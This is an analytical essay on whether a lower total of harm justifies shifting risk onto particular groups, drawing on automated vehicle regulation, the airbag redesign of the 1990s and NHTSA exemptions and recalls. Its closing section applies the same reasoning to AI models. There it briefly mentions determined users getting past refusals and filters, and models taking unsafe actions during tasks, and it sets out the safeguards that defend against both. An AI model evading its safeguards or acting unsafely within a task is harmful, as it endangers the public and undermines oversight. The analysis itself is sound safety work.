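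An expert group that advised the European Commission wrote *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The report's first recommendation, in Koopman and Widen's summary, is that no category of road user should face more risk of harm than before, even if net harm falls. The fifth is that automated vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities.

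Those inequalities are large. In Goodall's data, pedestrians die about 50 times as often per mile as people in cars, and about six times as often per hour. A rule that only forbids increases in risk does nothing to narrow this gap. FERSI's *Safety through automation* (2018), a position paper by European road safety research institutes, therefore calls for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists to benefit from automation too.

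British law reformers reached a similar position to the European group. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission wrote in their joint report of January 2022 that existing groups of road users should not face greater risks than they do now, and that they expected the government's safety standard to reflect this. They also suggested measuring whether the risk to disabled people rises, since public authorities have a legal duty to consider equality.

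According to Transport for London's evidence to the commissions, 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or were seriously injured in London in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. If automation cut the harm to car occupants by 80%, or 460 people, and raised the harm to the others by 10%, or about 315, the total would fall by about 145, but the larger and more exposed group would be worse off. Even if automation removed all harm to car occupants, an increase of about 18% for the others would cancel the gain.

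The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles, and to have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads that are safer overall than they would otherwise be. Neither aim mentions particular groups of people, so the protection of those groups depends on how the government words the principles.

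The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (17 June 2026) contains ten draft principles. Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Elsewhere, the department writes that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group. These are three different standards. Improving safety for all requires every group to become safer, while improving it at no group's expense requires only that no group become less safe. Ruling out only disproportionate increases allows some groups to face more risk, as long as the increase is not disproportionate.

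| Rule | Condition | Goodall's example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Total harm falls | passes |
| European expert group, 2020 | No category of road user faces more risk | fails |
| British law commissions, 2022 | No existing group faces more risk than now | fails |
| British draft principle 6, 2026 | No group faces a disproportionate increase | unclear |

The result under principle 6 is unclear because the department doesn't specify what an increase has to be proportionate to. An extra 100 pedestrian deaths may look modest compared with 1,000 lives saved, but they are a 25% increase in pedestrians' risk if only 400 died each year before. The proportionality test has some support among those it is meant to protect, since MCIA, the motorcycle industry's trade body, also asks for principles that prevent "disproportionate risks" from moving to vulnerable road users. However, MCIA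 wants those principles to be enforceable, which would require a defined limit.

Before drafting the principles, the department asked for evidence in 2025. Its summary of the 80 replies, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that 59 respondents answered the question of whether there should be a principle on equality and fairness, and 85% of them agreed. Many objected to a system that improves average safety while some road users gain nothing or are even made less safe. Opponents argued that the new UN rules already covered fairness, or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety. The respondents were mostly organisations and don't represent the public. Eleven were safety and road user groups, but none was a disability group.

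The principles are not yet in force. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to ask Parliament to approve the statement in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The department expects the wider legal framework to be ready in the second half of that year.

Pedestrians and cyclists communicate by eye contact and hand signals. For this reason Geffen, then policy director of the charity Cycling UK, expects in *Self-driving vehicles* that automated vehicles will get better than humans at avoiding other motor vehicles long before they can predict what pedestrians and cyclists will do. If regulators approved the vehicles as soon as they reduced total harm, occupants would gain at the expense of everyone else. He would at first allow self-driving only where the risk of injuring people outside motor vehicles is very low, for example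 on motorways.

Waymo's record so far does not support this. The company reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists, figures that the Department for Transport cites. But other operators may do worse, and "pedestrians" is a broad category. Respondents to the British call for evidence worried about children, whom sensors may miss because they are short, and about wheelchair users and people with guide dogs. A large gain for pedestrians overall could hide a loss for any of these groups.

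Dividing people into smaller groups makes changes in risk harder to measure. If a group accounts for a quarter of all deaths, a fleet must travel four times as far to provide equally good evidence about that group as about everyone. The British government already considers early fleets too small to test a numerical target even for everyone together. Having more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If analysts compare 20 groups whose risk has not changed, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the comparisons are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to be worse off.

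A regulator can't wait for certainty about every group, though. Koopman and Widen imagine a series of crashes at emergency scenes, after which public pressure forces the manufacturer to change its software before anyone knows whether human drivers do worse there. Acting this early seems reasonable when the pattern is clear and the remedy is cheap. If the regulator sets a strict rule on groups, it should name them in advance, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to hide a loss or invent one.

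### The passenger airbag in the United States

American car manufacturers unintentionally shifted harm in this way in the 1990s. An airbag has to fill the space in front of a person in about a twentieth of a second. The federal standard at the time included a 30 mph crash into a barrier with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. To stop the dummy, manufacturers fitted large bags that inflated with great force. These bags cushioned adults who sat well back, but in an otherwise minor crash a bag that was still expanding could kill a child who had slid forward during braking or a baby in a rear-facing seat close to the dashboard. Unlike the faulty airbag in the German ethics commission's example, these bags worked as designed.

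In 1997, researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that passenger airbags had cut front passengers' deaths in frontal crashes by 18%, but that the risk of dying in such a crash had risen by 34% for children under 10. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, investigated individual deaths, and by 2000 it had confirmed that airbags had killed 175 people since 1990, 104 of them children. It credited driver and passenger airbags together with saving more than 6,000 lives over the same period, or about 35 for every person killed.

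NHTSA changed the standard in March 1997, although the total alone gave no reason to change the air bags. Manufacturers could now use a gentler sled test for the unbelted dummy, which let them reduce the force of the bags by roughly 20 to 35%. This was also an offset, but in the opposite direction, because the agency expected weaker bags to save fewer unbelted adults in severe crashes. From 1998, owners could also get permission for an on-off switch if, for instance, they had to carry a baby in the front seat. A further rule in 2000 added tests with dummies representing babies, young children and small women, and manufacturers phased in bags that met it between 2003 and 2006.

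The feared loss mostly did not occur. NHTSA's 2006 evaluation of the redesigned bags found far fewer child deaths from inflating bags and about as much protection for teenagers and adults as before. Inflating airbags killed over 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, nearly 90% of them in vehicles built before 1998. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. The redesign explains only part of the fall in child deaths, since parents had also learned to put children in the back seat.

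The adults' gain had therefore not depended on the children's deaths. A regulator who accepted the offset because the total was good would have left in place a harm that engineers could largely remove. This was less obvious in 1997, when NHTSA had to choose between preventing child deaths it knew were happening and preventing adult deaths it expected.

### Arguments for and against the exchange

The strength of the moral arguments depends a good deal on whether the people who gain are also the people who lose. Suppose Goodall's figures are yearly changes in an invented country of 100 million people. If everyone rides in cars and walks equally much, each person's yearly risk of death falls by 10 in a million as an occupant and rises by 1 in a million as a pedestrian, a net fall of 9 in a million. If instead half the population never rides in a car, while everyone still walks equally much,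 the country saves the same 900 lives a year. But the yearly risk then falls by 19 in a million for each of the 50 million car users and rises by 1 in a million for everyone else.

Most real populations lie between these cases. If risk is proportional to travel, a person who rides a times the average distance and walks b times the average has a change in yearly risk, in millionths, of

−10a + b

This person loses only if b is more than ten times a. Commuters who walk to the station would gain, as would most car owners. The losers would be people who hardly ever ride in a car, such as some older people, children in poor families and people who can't afford a taxi.

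**Fewer deaths in total.** Someone who counts each death equally accepts the exchange in both versions of the country. The argument for this position is that a regulator who refuses the exchange to protect 100 pedestrians lets 1,000 car occupants die, and nobody can name the members of either group in advance. The position's weakness is that it ignores who was already badly off. Pedestrians face more danger per mile and per hour than car occupants, so a regulator could give their deaths extra weight. In this example, a pedestrian's death would have to count more than 10 times as much as a car occupant's before the exchange looked bad, so a moderate concern for the worse off isn't enough to reject it.

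Some philosophers, including Johann Frick, judge a risky policy by what it offers each person before anyone knows who will be hurt. On this view, if everyone's chances improve, nobody has a strong complaint, even though some people will die who would otherwise have lived. The German ethics commission's comparison with vaccination rests on a similar idea. This argument fully supports the exchange when everyone rides and walks equally, but people who never ride have a reason to object.

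Suppose that road deaths in an invented country fall from 10,000 to 5,000 a year, but all the remaining deaths are among the 5 million children who take the school bus. Each of those children now faces a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the old national average.

A person's prospects also depend on what people know. In the early 1990s, an American parent might have thought that a passenger airbag improved every passenger's chances. Anyone who knew how the bags inflated could have predicted that a baby in a rear-facing child seat in the front would be worse off. When engineers can identify such a group beforehand, an average benefit across all passengers doesn't answer a complaint made on the group's behalf.

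Airbags endangered some people as children but would protect the same people for decades as adults, so they probably lowered most people's lifetime risk. But the danger came first, and children killed by airbags never reached the years in which they would have benefited. A lower lifetime risk justifies such an exchange much better when the benefit comes before the danger or at the same time.

The philosopher John Rawls objected that adding up gains and losses across society treats many separate people as if they were one. A gain to a motorist does not compensate a pedestrian who never drives. This objection is much weaker if everyone rides and walks the same amount, because each person's loss then comes with a larger gain of their own. The remaining question is whether the extra deaths were avoidable.

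Where the groups differ, a rule that protects each of them may still lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a better sensor would prevent the 100 extra pedestrian deaths, but its price slows adoption of the vehicles, so they save fewer occupants. If they still save 950, the rule raises the net number of lives saved from 900 to 950. If they save only 800, the rule lowers it by 100. Defenders of a strict rule have to accept the second result too, though they can reply that a manufacturer will more readily look for a cheap sensor if it can't sell vehicles without one.

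One version of the objection applies even when the same people run both risks. Koopman and Widen base a driving rule on the German commission's ban on sacrificing one person to save several. Once a collision looks likely, the vehicle may steer to reduce harm, but not towards anyone who wasn't already in danger. For instance, it may not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian. If everyone rides and walks equally, allowing the swerve would probably lower everyone's risk, so an argument from prospects would favour it. People who still reject the swerve are objecting to the deliberate choice of a particular victim. That concern applies to decisions in an emergency, and much less to statistical side effects such as those in Goodall's example. Koopman and Widen expect such emergencies to be a small fraction of crashes and accept that their rule may not minimise harm.

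Buyers choose the risks of an automated car, but the British law commissions note that other road users often have the new risk imposed on them without their agreement. A strict consent requirement would forbid all traffic, because pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more workable condition, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to that person's advantage.

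People who both ride and walk share in the benefit, so they cannot complain of being exposed to risk without benefit. They can still complain that they did not consent, since they might have preferred the old mix of risks and never had a choice. Airbag switches in the United States gave some owners that choice, but parents were choosing for the children who bore the risk. People who never ride have both complaints, unless they benefit in some other way, such as from having fewer drunk drivers on the road. An analyst should count such benefits, but only after checking that these people receive them.

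Koopman and Widen also treat present and future road users as separate groups. In their view, the temporary increase in deaths that Junietz and colleagues would tolerate moves risk from future road users to present ones. Koopman and Widen ask how far to discount the later benefit, given that it is distant and may never arrive. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 100 lives saved in 20 years count as about 55 today, or about 28 if the improvement has only an even chance of happening. However, many of today's road users will still be using the roads in 20 years, so the two groups overlap.

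### What people accept when asked

Most surveys on automated vehicles ask how low the total risk has to be. Goodall reviews two of them. In a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin in China, half the respondents accepted 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers, but only 0.028 for automated vehicles. The questionnaire gave death rates about a quarter of the real American ones, which may have lowered their answers. In the other survey, 504 people recruited online first ranked their own driving against everyone else's. The median respondent wanted an automated vehicle to be 8.7 percentile points safer than themselves. Both surveys asked about an overall level of safety, so a regulator can't learn from them whether people would accept new victims in return for a much lower total.

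Bonnefon, who contributed to the European report, had tested a starker choice with Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan in online surveys published in 2016. In one of them, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for an automated car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants were much less keen to buy a car that would sacrifice them. But the researchers asked about a single emergency in which the victim is certain, not about a small change in everyone's risk.

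The experiment closest to the airbag history is one Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published in 2003. Participants chose between two cars with different airbags. With the first airbag, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance that the force of the airbag itself would kill the driver. The second airbag nearly halves the risk, from 2% to 1.01%, yet many participants chose the first. Koehler and Gershoff called this betrayal aversion, an especially strong reaction to harm caused by something meant to protect people.

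In this experiment the same person ran both risks, so there was no unfairness between groups. Participants still turned down an offset that improved their own chances. A public outcry over a new kind of victim is therefore weak evidence that an exchange is unfair, because people may object just as strongly when no one else bears the added risk. To separate objections to unfairness from objections to the exchange itself, a researcher would have to give some respondents an exchange in which everyone shares both risks, and give others the same totals with separate winners and losers.

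## Rules that judge one hazard whatever the total

NHTSA, the regulator that changed the airbag standard, applies two opposite rules on offsetting under American vehicle law. A manufacturer seeking an exemption from a safety standard can rely on the overall safety of its vehicle, but it must recall and repair a vehicle that has a dangerous feature, however safe the rest of the vehicle is.

### Exemptions that credit the whole vehicle

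Section 30113 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *General exemptions*, allows the transport secretary to temporarily exempt vehicles from a safety standard. The exemption must be in the public interest and meet one of four other conditions, which treat safety quite differently.

| Ground for the exemption | What the manufacturer must show about safety |
|---|---|
| Economic hardship | No specific level |
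| New safety feature | The feature is at least as safe as the standard |
| Low-emission vehicle | The vehicle's safety does not fall unreasonably |
| Overall safety | The vehicle's "overall safety level" is at least equal to that of nonexempt vehicles |

Only the last ground is a global-equivalence criterion. A manufacturer that uses it must submit a detailed analysis, may sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months, and must reapply after at most two years. The sales cap and the time limit reduce the harm if an offset turns out badly.

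The wording does not specify the baseline. "Nonexempt vehicles" could mean the average car on the road, a new car of the same class, or the same vehicle with the missing parts fitted. The choice of baseline largely determines what a manufacturer can offset, as the first exemption for a driverless vehicle shows.

Nuro, a robot delivery company, applied in October 2018 for a temporary exemption for the R2X, an electric vehicle that carries only goods and travels at up to 25 mph. It wanted to leave out mirrors and an approved windscreen, and to keep the reversing camera's image on after reversing. In *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), NHTSA compared two nearly identical versions of the R2X, one that complied with the standard and one that did not, and then considered each requirement in turn.

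| Requirement | Purpose | Loss without it | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | Show a human driver the surroundings | None, because the software uses cameras and other sensors | No protruding mirrors that might strike someone |
| Approved windscreen | Protect occupants and keep the driver's view clear | None, because nobody is on board | None needed |
| Camera image that switches off after reversing | Avoid distracting the driver | None | The software can always see what is behind |

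Every entry in the loss column is "none", so NHTSA had no losses to offset. It granted the exemption partly on the overall-safety ground, but proved the case one requirement at a time, much as French teams prove GAME.

This baseline has a less obvious effect. Let D be the risk from the way the software drives, P the remaining risk of the compliant vehicle and P′ that of the exempt one. The comparison is then

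(D + P′) − (D + P) = P′ − P

D, the risk from the driving software, cancels out because the compliant version has the same software. Good software therefore can't make up for a missing part, and bad software doesn't count against the exemption. NHTSA reasoned that no federal standard covered how well such software drives, so Nuro could have installed it in a compliant vehicle, provided that the vehicle had no defect posing an unreasonable risk. It attached reporting conditions and kept all its enforcement powers. Recall law therefore had to cover the risk of the software driving badly, which most people would worry about first.

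Zoox's robotaxi was a harder case because it carries passengers. NHTSA (2026) used the overall-safety ground to exempt it from parts of eight standards from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Some of these standards, such as those on windscreen wipers, mainly serve a driver. Others, on glazing and on protecting occupants in a crash, matter to passengers too, so Nuro's argument that nobody is on board could not cover all eight.

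NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, again compared system with system when he said that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle" (Roy, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, Reuters). He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving would work properly. Zoox must therefore report crashes and inappropriate stops, and it needs operational authorisations, which NHTSA can widen as the technology matures. These conditions address D, which the Nuro comparison left out.

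TTD (2026), a federation of American transport unions, had asked NHTSA to reject the application. It argued that Zoox had not supplied comprehensive, transparent and verifiable information, and so had not shown equivalent safety.

Aircraft certification lets a manufacturer compensate for an unmet airworthiness provision, but not for a feature that makes the aircraft unsafe, however safe the rest of the aircraft is. Under section 21.21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an aircraft may fail to meet a provision if the failure is "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) documents these decisions provision by provision and names the design features that compensate. It must also find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for the aircraft's category.

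### Defects that a good record does not excuse

The US Vehicle Safety Act defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of death or injury in them. A manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect must notify NHTSA and the owners, and repair the defect free of charge. It can ask NHTSA for an exemption if the defect is inconsequential, but that depends on how much the defect itself affects safety, not on how safe the vehicle is otherwise.

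Koopman and Widen list the factors for judging whether a risk is unreasonable: the usefulness of the product, people's exposure, the severity and likelihood of harm, the state of the art, and whether another design could feasibly remove the risk. They write that in practice NHTSA applies this test to single features, usually after complaints or crashes. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the agency has not historically considered a vehicle's net risk in these decisions.

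In January 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars over a feature that worked as designed. In some modes, its test version of "Full Self-Driving" rolled through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph, but only if speed limits were low and the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla switched the feature off with a software update and said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said there had been no safety issue, because the cars slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the way was clear.

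Tesla also published a favourable overall crash rate. For the last quarter of 2021, it reported one crash per 4.31 million miles with its Autopilot driving aid switched on, against one per 484,000 miles for American traffic in general. The comparison is poor because drivers used Autopilot mostly on motorways and in fairly new cars, and Autopilot was a different product from the recalled one. But a better comparison would not have prevented the recall, which was based on what the cars did at stop signs.

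Koopman and Widen consider a case in which rolling stops lower total harm because fewer drivers hit the car from behind. Suppose the feature prevents 50 injuries in rear-end collisions and causes 20 among people crossing the road. The lower total favors keeping the feature, but Koopman and Widen would still expect people to regard it as an unreasonable risk because the manufacturer has programmed the car to break traffic law. They think a manufacturer that finds a law too strict should try to get it changed.

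There is also an engineering reason to distrust this offset. The car rolls on when it detects nobody, so the feature is most dangerous when detection has failed. With a full stop, the software has more time to notice someone it missed, and the car behaves as that person expects. The figure of 20 injuries is therefore likely to be the least certain number in the sum, and the manufacturer estimates it.

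Waymo's school-bus recall is a harder test of the rule, because the company's overall safety record is much better established. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that was stopped with its lights flashing, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had updated its software. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars, though it knew of no injuries. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company was proud of having twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, but that its cars should behave better around school buses.

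Peña did not argue that Waymo's crash record excused its cars for passing stopped school buses. The defect had caused no crashes, so comparing crash totals could not have led to the recall. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, tens of millions of times a year in the United States according to a survey of bus drivers, so Waymo's cars may not have been worse than average. But Austin's school police said that about 98% of drivers who receive one ticket for this never receive another. Waymo's cars passed more stopped buses after the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation.

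Koopman and Widen apply the same reasoning to responsibility for a single crash. They write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A computer driver that halves road deaths should likewise not be excused when it runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. Courts may consider a good record when choosing a penalty, but not when deciding whether the driver was at fault.

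NHTSA can apply both rules to one company within a short time, as it did with Zoox. According to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, the exemption came after a recent software recall over driving in heavy smoke. The smoke defect did not prevent the exemption, and it was not covered by the finding that the car was as safe overall as a compliant one.

Recall law can miss harm that is spread across many different mistakes. Suppose a fleet causes 120 serious injuries over a distance where human drivers would cause 100, and the 120 come from 60 different mistakes that injure two people each. A comparison of totals would show that the fleet causes 20% more serious injuries than the drivers it replaces, but NHTSA may find no defect to recall because no single mistake stands out. Koopman and Widen think that banning a whole vehicle because of its overall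 crash rate would be a dramatic departure from the agency's practice.

### Positive risk balance and unreasonable risk

In a 2021 paper on how a positive risk balance relates to the absence of unreasonable risk, Waymo safety researcher Francesca Favarò began with the need to agree on what each term means. The definitions differ. The car industry's standard ISO 26262, quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". In practice, manufacturers who follow it reduce each hazard until none is unreasonable on its own, and the standard does not explicitly require them to add the risks up. UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, highly recommends adding them up. The European regulation on automated vehicles includes a comparison of total risk in its definition of unreasonable risk.

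A positive balance limits only total risk. If a regulator judges each hazard separately for unreasonable risk, the new system is free of unreasonable risk only if rᵢ′ ≤ uᵢ for every hazard i, where rᵢ′ is the new system's risk from hazard i and uᵢ is the highest risk the regulator would call reasonable for that hazard.

The limit uᵢ can be lower than the old risk if a cheap remedy has made the old level indefensible, or higher if the hazard is new and nobody can remove it entirely. A positive balance therefore does not imply that every single risk is reasonable, nor the reverse. The overturned-lorry shuttles have a positive balance, but as with the German ethics rules, this does not settle whether their risk is reasonable. The fleet with 60 scattered mistakes has a negative balance, though it may have no single unreasonable risk.

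However, a system that meets every limit uᵢ must have a positive balance if the limits add up to less than the baseline's total and the list of hazards is complete. Regulators and manufacturers can use this in a safety case, as a later example shows.

Waymo bases its safety case on the absence of unreasonable risk. A 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues makes this the top claim and sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its behaviour on the road or its operation in service. In a 2025 paper on approving new software, predicted collision risk is one of several acceptance criteria. When telling the public about safety, however, both Waymo and Cruise mainly promoted positive risk balance, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*.

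### Combined criteria and the risk subsidy

Koopman and Widen want a computer driver to meet six criteria at once, each of which rules out a different way of using a good total to excuse a problem.

| Criterion | What a good total could otherwise excuse |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance against a like-for-like baseline | A weak computer driver in a car with better equipment or on easier roads |
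| No net transfer of risk to vulnerable or disadvantaged groups | More deaths among pedestrians |
| Hardly any negligent driving, and good defensive driving | Running red lights, or turning in front of speeding cars |
| Conformity with the industry's safety standards | Missing hazard analysis |
| No unreasonable risk in any single behaviour | A known fault that the manufacturer could repair |
| Attention to ethics and equity | Testing immature vehicles mostly in poor districts |

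The last row reflects a real case. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents with robotaxis, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district.

Under the criterion on negligence, a manufacturer can also hide harm by counting only the crashes for which its vehicle was to blame. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that brake so unpredictably that other drivers run into them from behind twice as often as into ordinary cars, and the law blames the driver behind every time. They therefore want a manufacturer's vehicles to do better than human drivers both on the crashes they cause and on all crashes.

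The like-for-like baseline in the first row addresses what they call a *risk subsidy*. A manufacturer fits automatic emergency braking, which makes the car safer, and then adds a computer driver that makes it less safe, but not by enough to use up the gain. In invented figures:

| | Serious crashes per 100 million km |
|---|---|
| Average car on the road, human driver, often without automatic braking | 100 |
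| New car, human driver, automatic braking | 80 |
| Same new car, computer driver, automatic braking | 90 |

Compared with the average car, the computer-driven one has 10% fewer serious crashes. The change has two parts:

90 − 100 = (80 − 100) + (90 − 80) = −20 + 10

The brakes prevent 20 crashes and the computer driver causes 10. The computer-driven car has 12.5% more crashes than the same car driven by a person.

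Koopman and Widen support the possibility with a 2023 analysis by Goodall, which they cite as finding an 11% higher adjusted crash rate with an automation feature on than with it off. Goodall's own summary is more cautious. The manufacturer had reported 43% fewer crashes with the feature on, and this advantage shrank to 10% after he allowed for how much of the driving was on motorways. The 11% is how much adjusting for drivers' ages would raise the reported crash rates. The analysis shows that most of the claimed gain came from easier roads, but it does not establish that the feature made driving more dangerous.

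A buyer who trades in an old car for the computer-driven one is safer, whatever the source of the improvement, and a regulator who must choose between the two cars should count that. But the buyer could also have had the new car without the computer driver, and with fewer crashes. The added ten crashes could be avoided without any loss of safety, which is why Koopman and Widen think the public might see the 10% claim as misleading. Some robotaxis have no seat for a human driver, so the closest comparison for them is a human-driven car of the same age with the same braking aids.

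### One claim, written twice

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes replacing the single measure of risk with a set of safety constraints, which may include limits on the total, on individual risks and on patterns of harm. A system is acceptable if its safety case shows that it meets them all. The difference is easiest to see in the wording of a claim. A developer of the invented shuttles could write:

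> The automated shuttles are safer overall than the shuttles they replace.

This sentence is true of the shuttles in the opening example, whose total is 10 against 14 per billion km, even though they keep driving into overturned lorries. It would also be true of a shuttle whose whole advantage came from better brakes.

Suppose now that the developer adds a radar that stops the shuttle for any large stationary object. Simulations suggest that crashes into overturned lorries fall from 2 to 0.4 per billion km, and each such crash kills one passenger and seriously injures five on average. Ordinary collisions cause 4 deaths and 30 serious injuries, as before. The developer could then write the following, with all figures in deaths per billion km and a serious injury counted as a tenth of a death:

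> On the same routes, the automated shuttles cause total harm of 7.6, against 14 for human-driven shuttles with the same automatic brakes. The total is lower whatever weight a serious injury is given. Ordinary collisions cause no more than 9, and crashes into overturned lorries no more than 1.5. Harm to passengers stays below 5 and harm to people outside the shuttles below 9, the levels for the human-driven shuttles. The best estimates are 3.1 and 4.5. Two hazards have grown, and the table gives their size and the evidence. We will withdraw this claim if the shuttles drive into overturned lorries twice in their first 500 million km, or if either group's harm exceeds its limit over the first billion km.

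| Hazard that has grown | Human-driven | Automated, best estimate | Automated, upper limit | Cap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into an overturned lorry | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Simulation, and 300 track tests without a failure |
| Being hit from behind after a needless stop (part of ordinary collisions) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Crash reports |

If the second row had been counted under "ordinary collisions", the much larger decreases there would have hidden it. The upper limit in the first row comes from the 3/D rule. With 300 tests and no failures, the rule puts the failure rate below 3/300, or 1%. If shuttles meet 100 overturned lorries per billion km, there should be at most one crash per billion km, with a harm of 1.5.

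The two caps on the main hazards add up to 10.5, less than the baseline's 14, so a fleet that stays within both has a lower total unless the list omits a hazard. The separate claim about the total accounts for any omitted hazard once the shuttles have their own accident records.

The developer chose the withdrawal condition by calculation. If the true rate were the estimated 0.4 crashes per billion km, the chance of two or more crashes in 500 million km would be about 2%, so two crashes would be strong evidence against the estimate. They would be weaker evidence that the cap had been broken, since even a fleet exactly at the cap has a 9% chance of two or more. The developer accepts sometimes withdrawing when the cap has not been broken so that it can react early. After a single crash, it should pause driving on fast roads until it knows the cause.

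### When a cap costs lives

A cap on one hazard can keep a life-saving system off the road. The shuttles without the radar cause 4 fewer deaths or their equivalent per billion km than the old ones, but their lorry crashes cause 3 per billion km, twice the cap. If no radar or other remedy existed, a regulator who enforced the cap would give up a net gain of 4 to prevent a harm of 3. A rule that no hazard may increase would have excluded even seat belts, which occasionally trap someone, but a small positive cap would have allowed them.

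Having more caps makes a good system more likely to fail one by bad luck, just as comparing many groups of people produces false alarms. If a good system has a 90% chance of passing each of 30 independent tests, it has only about a 4% chance of passing them all. Strict limits on every hazard would therefore reject most good systems. Developers and regulators can avoid this by reserving separate tests for hazards that are new or have grown, and relying on the total for the rest.

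Koopman and Widen reply to the RAND argument about waiting that manufacturers could prevent some systematic losses at reasonable cost. This is true of the school buses and the stop signs. The reply doesn't work for hazards with no known remedy, but their own criterion is also less strict there, because whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on whether reducing it is feasible. A numerical cap doesn't adjust for feasibility, but manufacturers can't argue their way past it as easily as they can dispute what counts as "unreasonable."

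A regulator can keep a numerical cap on one hazard without automatically refusing every vehicle that exceeds it. The manufacturer would have to show that no affordable remedy exists, and the regulator would publish its reasons and limit the fleet. The American exemption rules already have limits of this type. If 2,500 of the shuttles without radar each drove 60,000 km a year, they would cause harm equivalent to about 0.45 deaths a year by driving into lorries, but would reduce total harm by the equivalent of about 0.6 deaths a year. After two years, the manufacturer would have to apply again and explain why it still had no remedy.

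## AI models that refuse more and know more

A company that replaces one AI model with another can face the same kind of offset as a manufacturer of automated cars. The new model may refuse more of the harmful requests it receives, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a poison. But it also knows more and reasons better, so any harmful answer it gives is more useful to the person who asked.

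Suppose that people send 1,000 harmful requests a month. The old model answers 100 of them, and each answer gives 1 unit of help towards harm. The new model answers only 10, but each answer gives 5 units, so total help falls from 100 units to 50. This is the familiar calculation of frequency times severity, applied to answers instead of accidents. Because the new model answers a tenth as often, total help stays below the old level as long as each new answer gives less than ten times as much help as an old one.

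If q more requests come from people whom the safeguards never stop, both models answer all of them, so the totals become 100 + q for the old model and 50 + 5q for the new one. The new model is worse once q exceeds 12.5.

| Requests that safeguards never touch | Help from the old model | Help from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 110 | 100 |
| 12.5 (break-even) | 112.5 | 112.5 |
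| 50 | 150 | 300 |

Thirteen such requests for every 1,000 ordinary ones are enough to make the new model worse than the old one. Even if the new model refused all 1,000 ordinary requests, it would still be worse once q exceeded 25.

### Where refusals work and where they don't

The size of q depends on how people reach the model's knowledge. A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for.

| Channel of harm | Source of the harm | What mainly limits it |
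|---|---|---|
| Casual misuse | People who ask directly and give up after a refusal | Refusals and filters |
| Determined misuse | People who work at getting past the safeguards | Filters, checks on users, monitoring, quick repairs |
| Stolen or openly released files | Anyone with a copy of the model | Security before a theft, and gaps in what the model knows |
| The model's own unsafe actions | The model, while it carries out a task | Training, limited access, supervision |

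Refusals mainly affect casual misuse. Skilled people can sometimes get past safeguards, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that sophisticated actors know how to hide their intent. AI companies therefore add further safeguards. Anthropic lists its own in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. They include real-time filters for dangerous biology and chemistry, a bounty programme for testing those filters, rapid responses when someone gets past them, and measures against theft of the model's files.

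Filters can restore the offset if they improve along with the model's abilities. If the new model's filters let through a share p of the q determined requests, while the old model's safeguards let all of them through, the new total is 50 + 5pq. At p = 0.2, filters stop four determined requests in five, which cancels the fivefold increase in help, and the new model is better for any q. If a later model gave 20 units of help per answer, its filters would have to stop 95% of determined requests to cancel the increase.

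Anthropic has also used an older model to limit the help users can get. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that queries on some risky topics go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the invented example, any request the filter catches would then bring at most the help the old model gives, and only requests the filter misses could bring 5 units.

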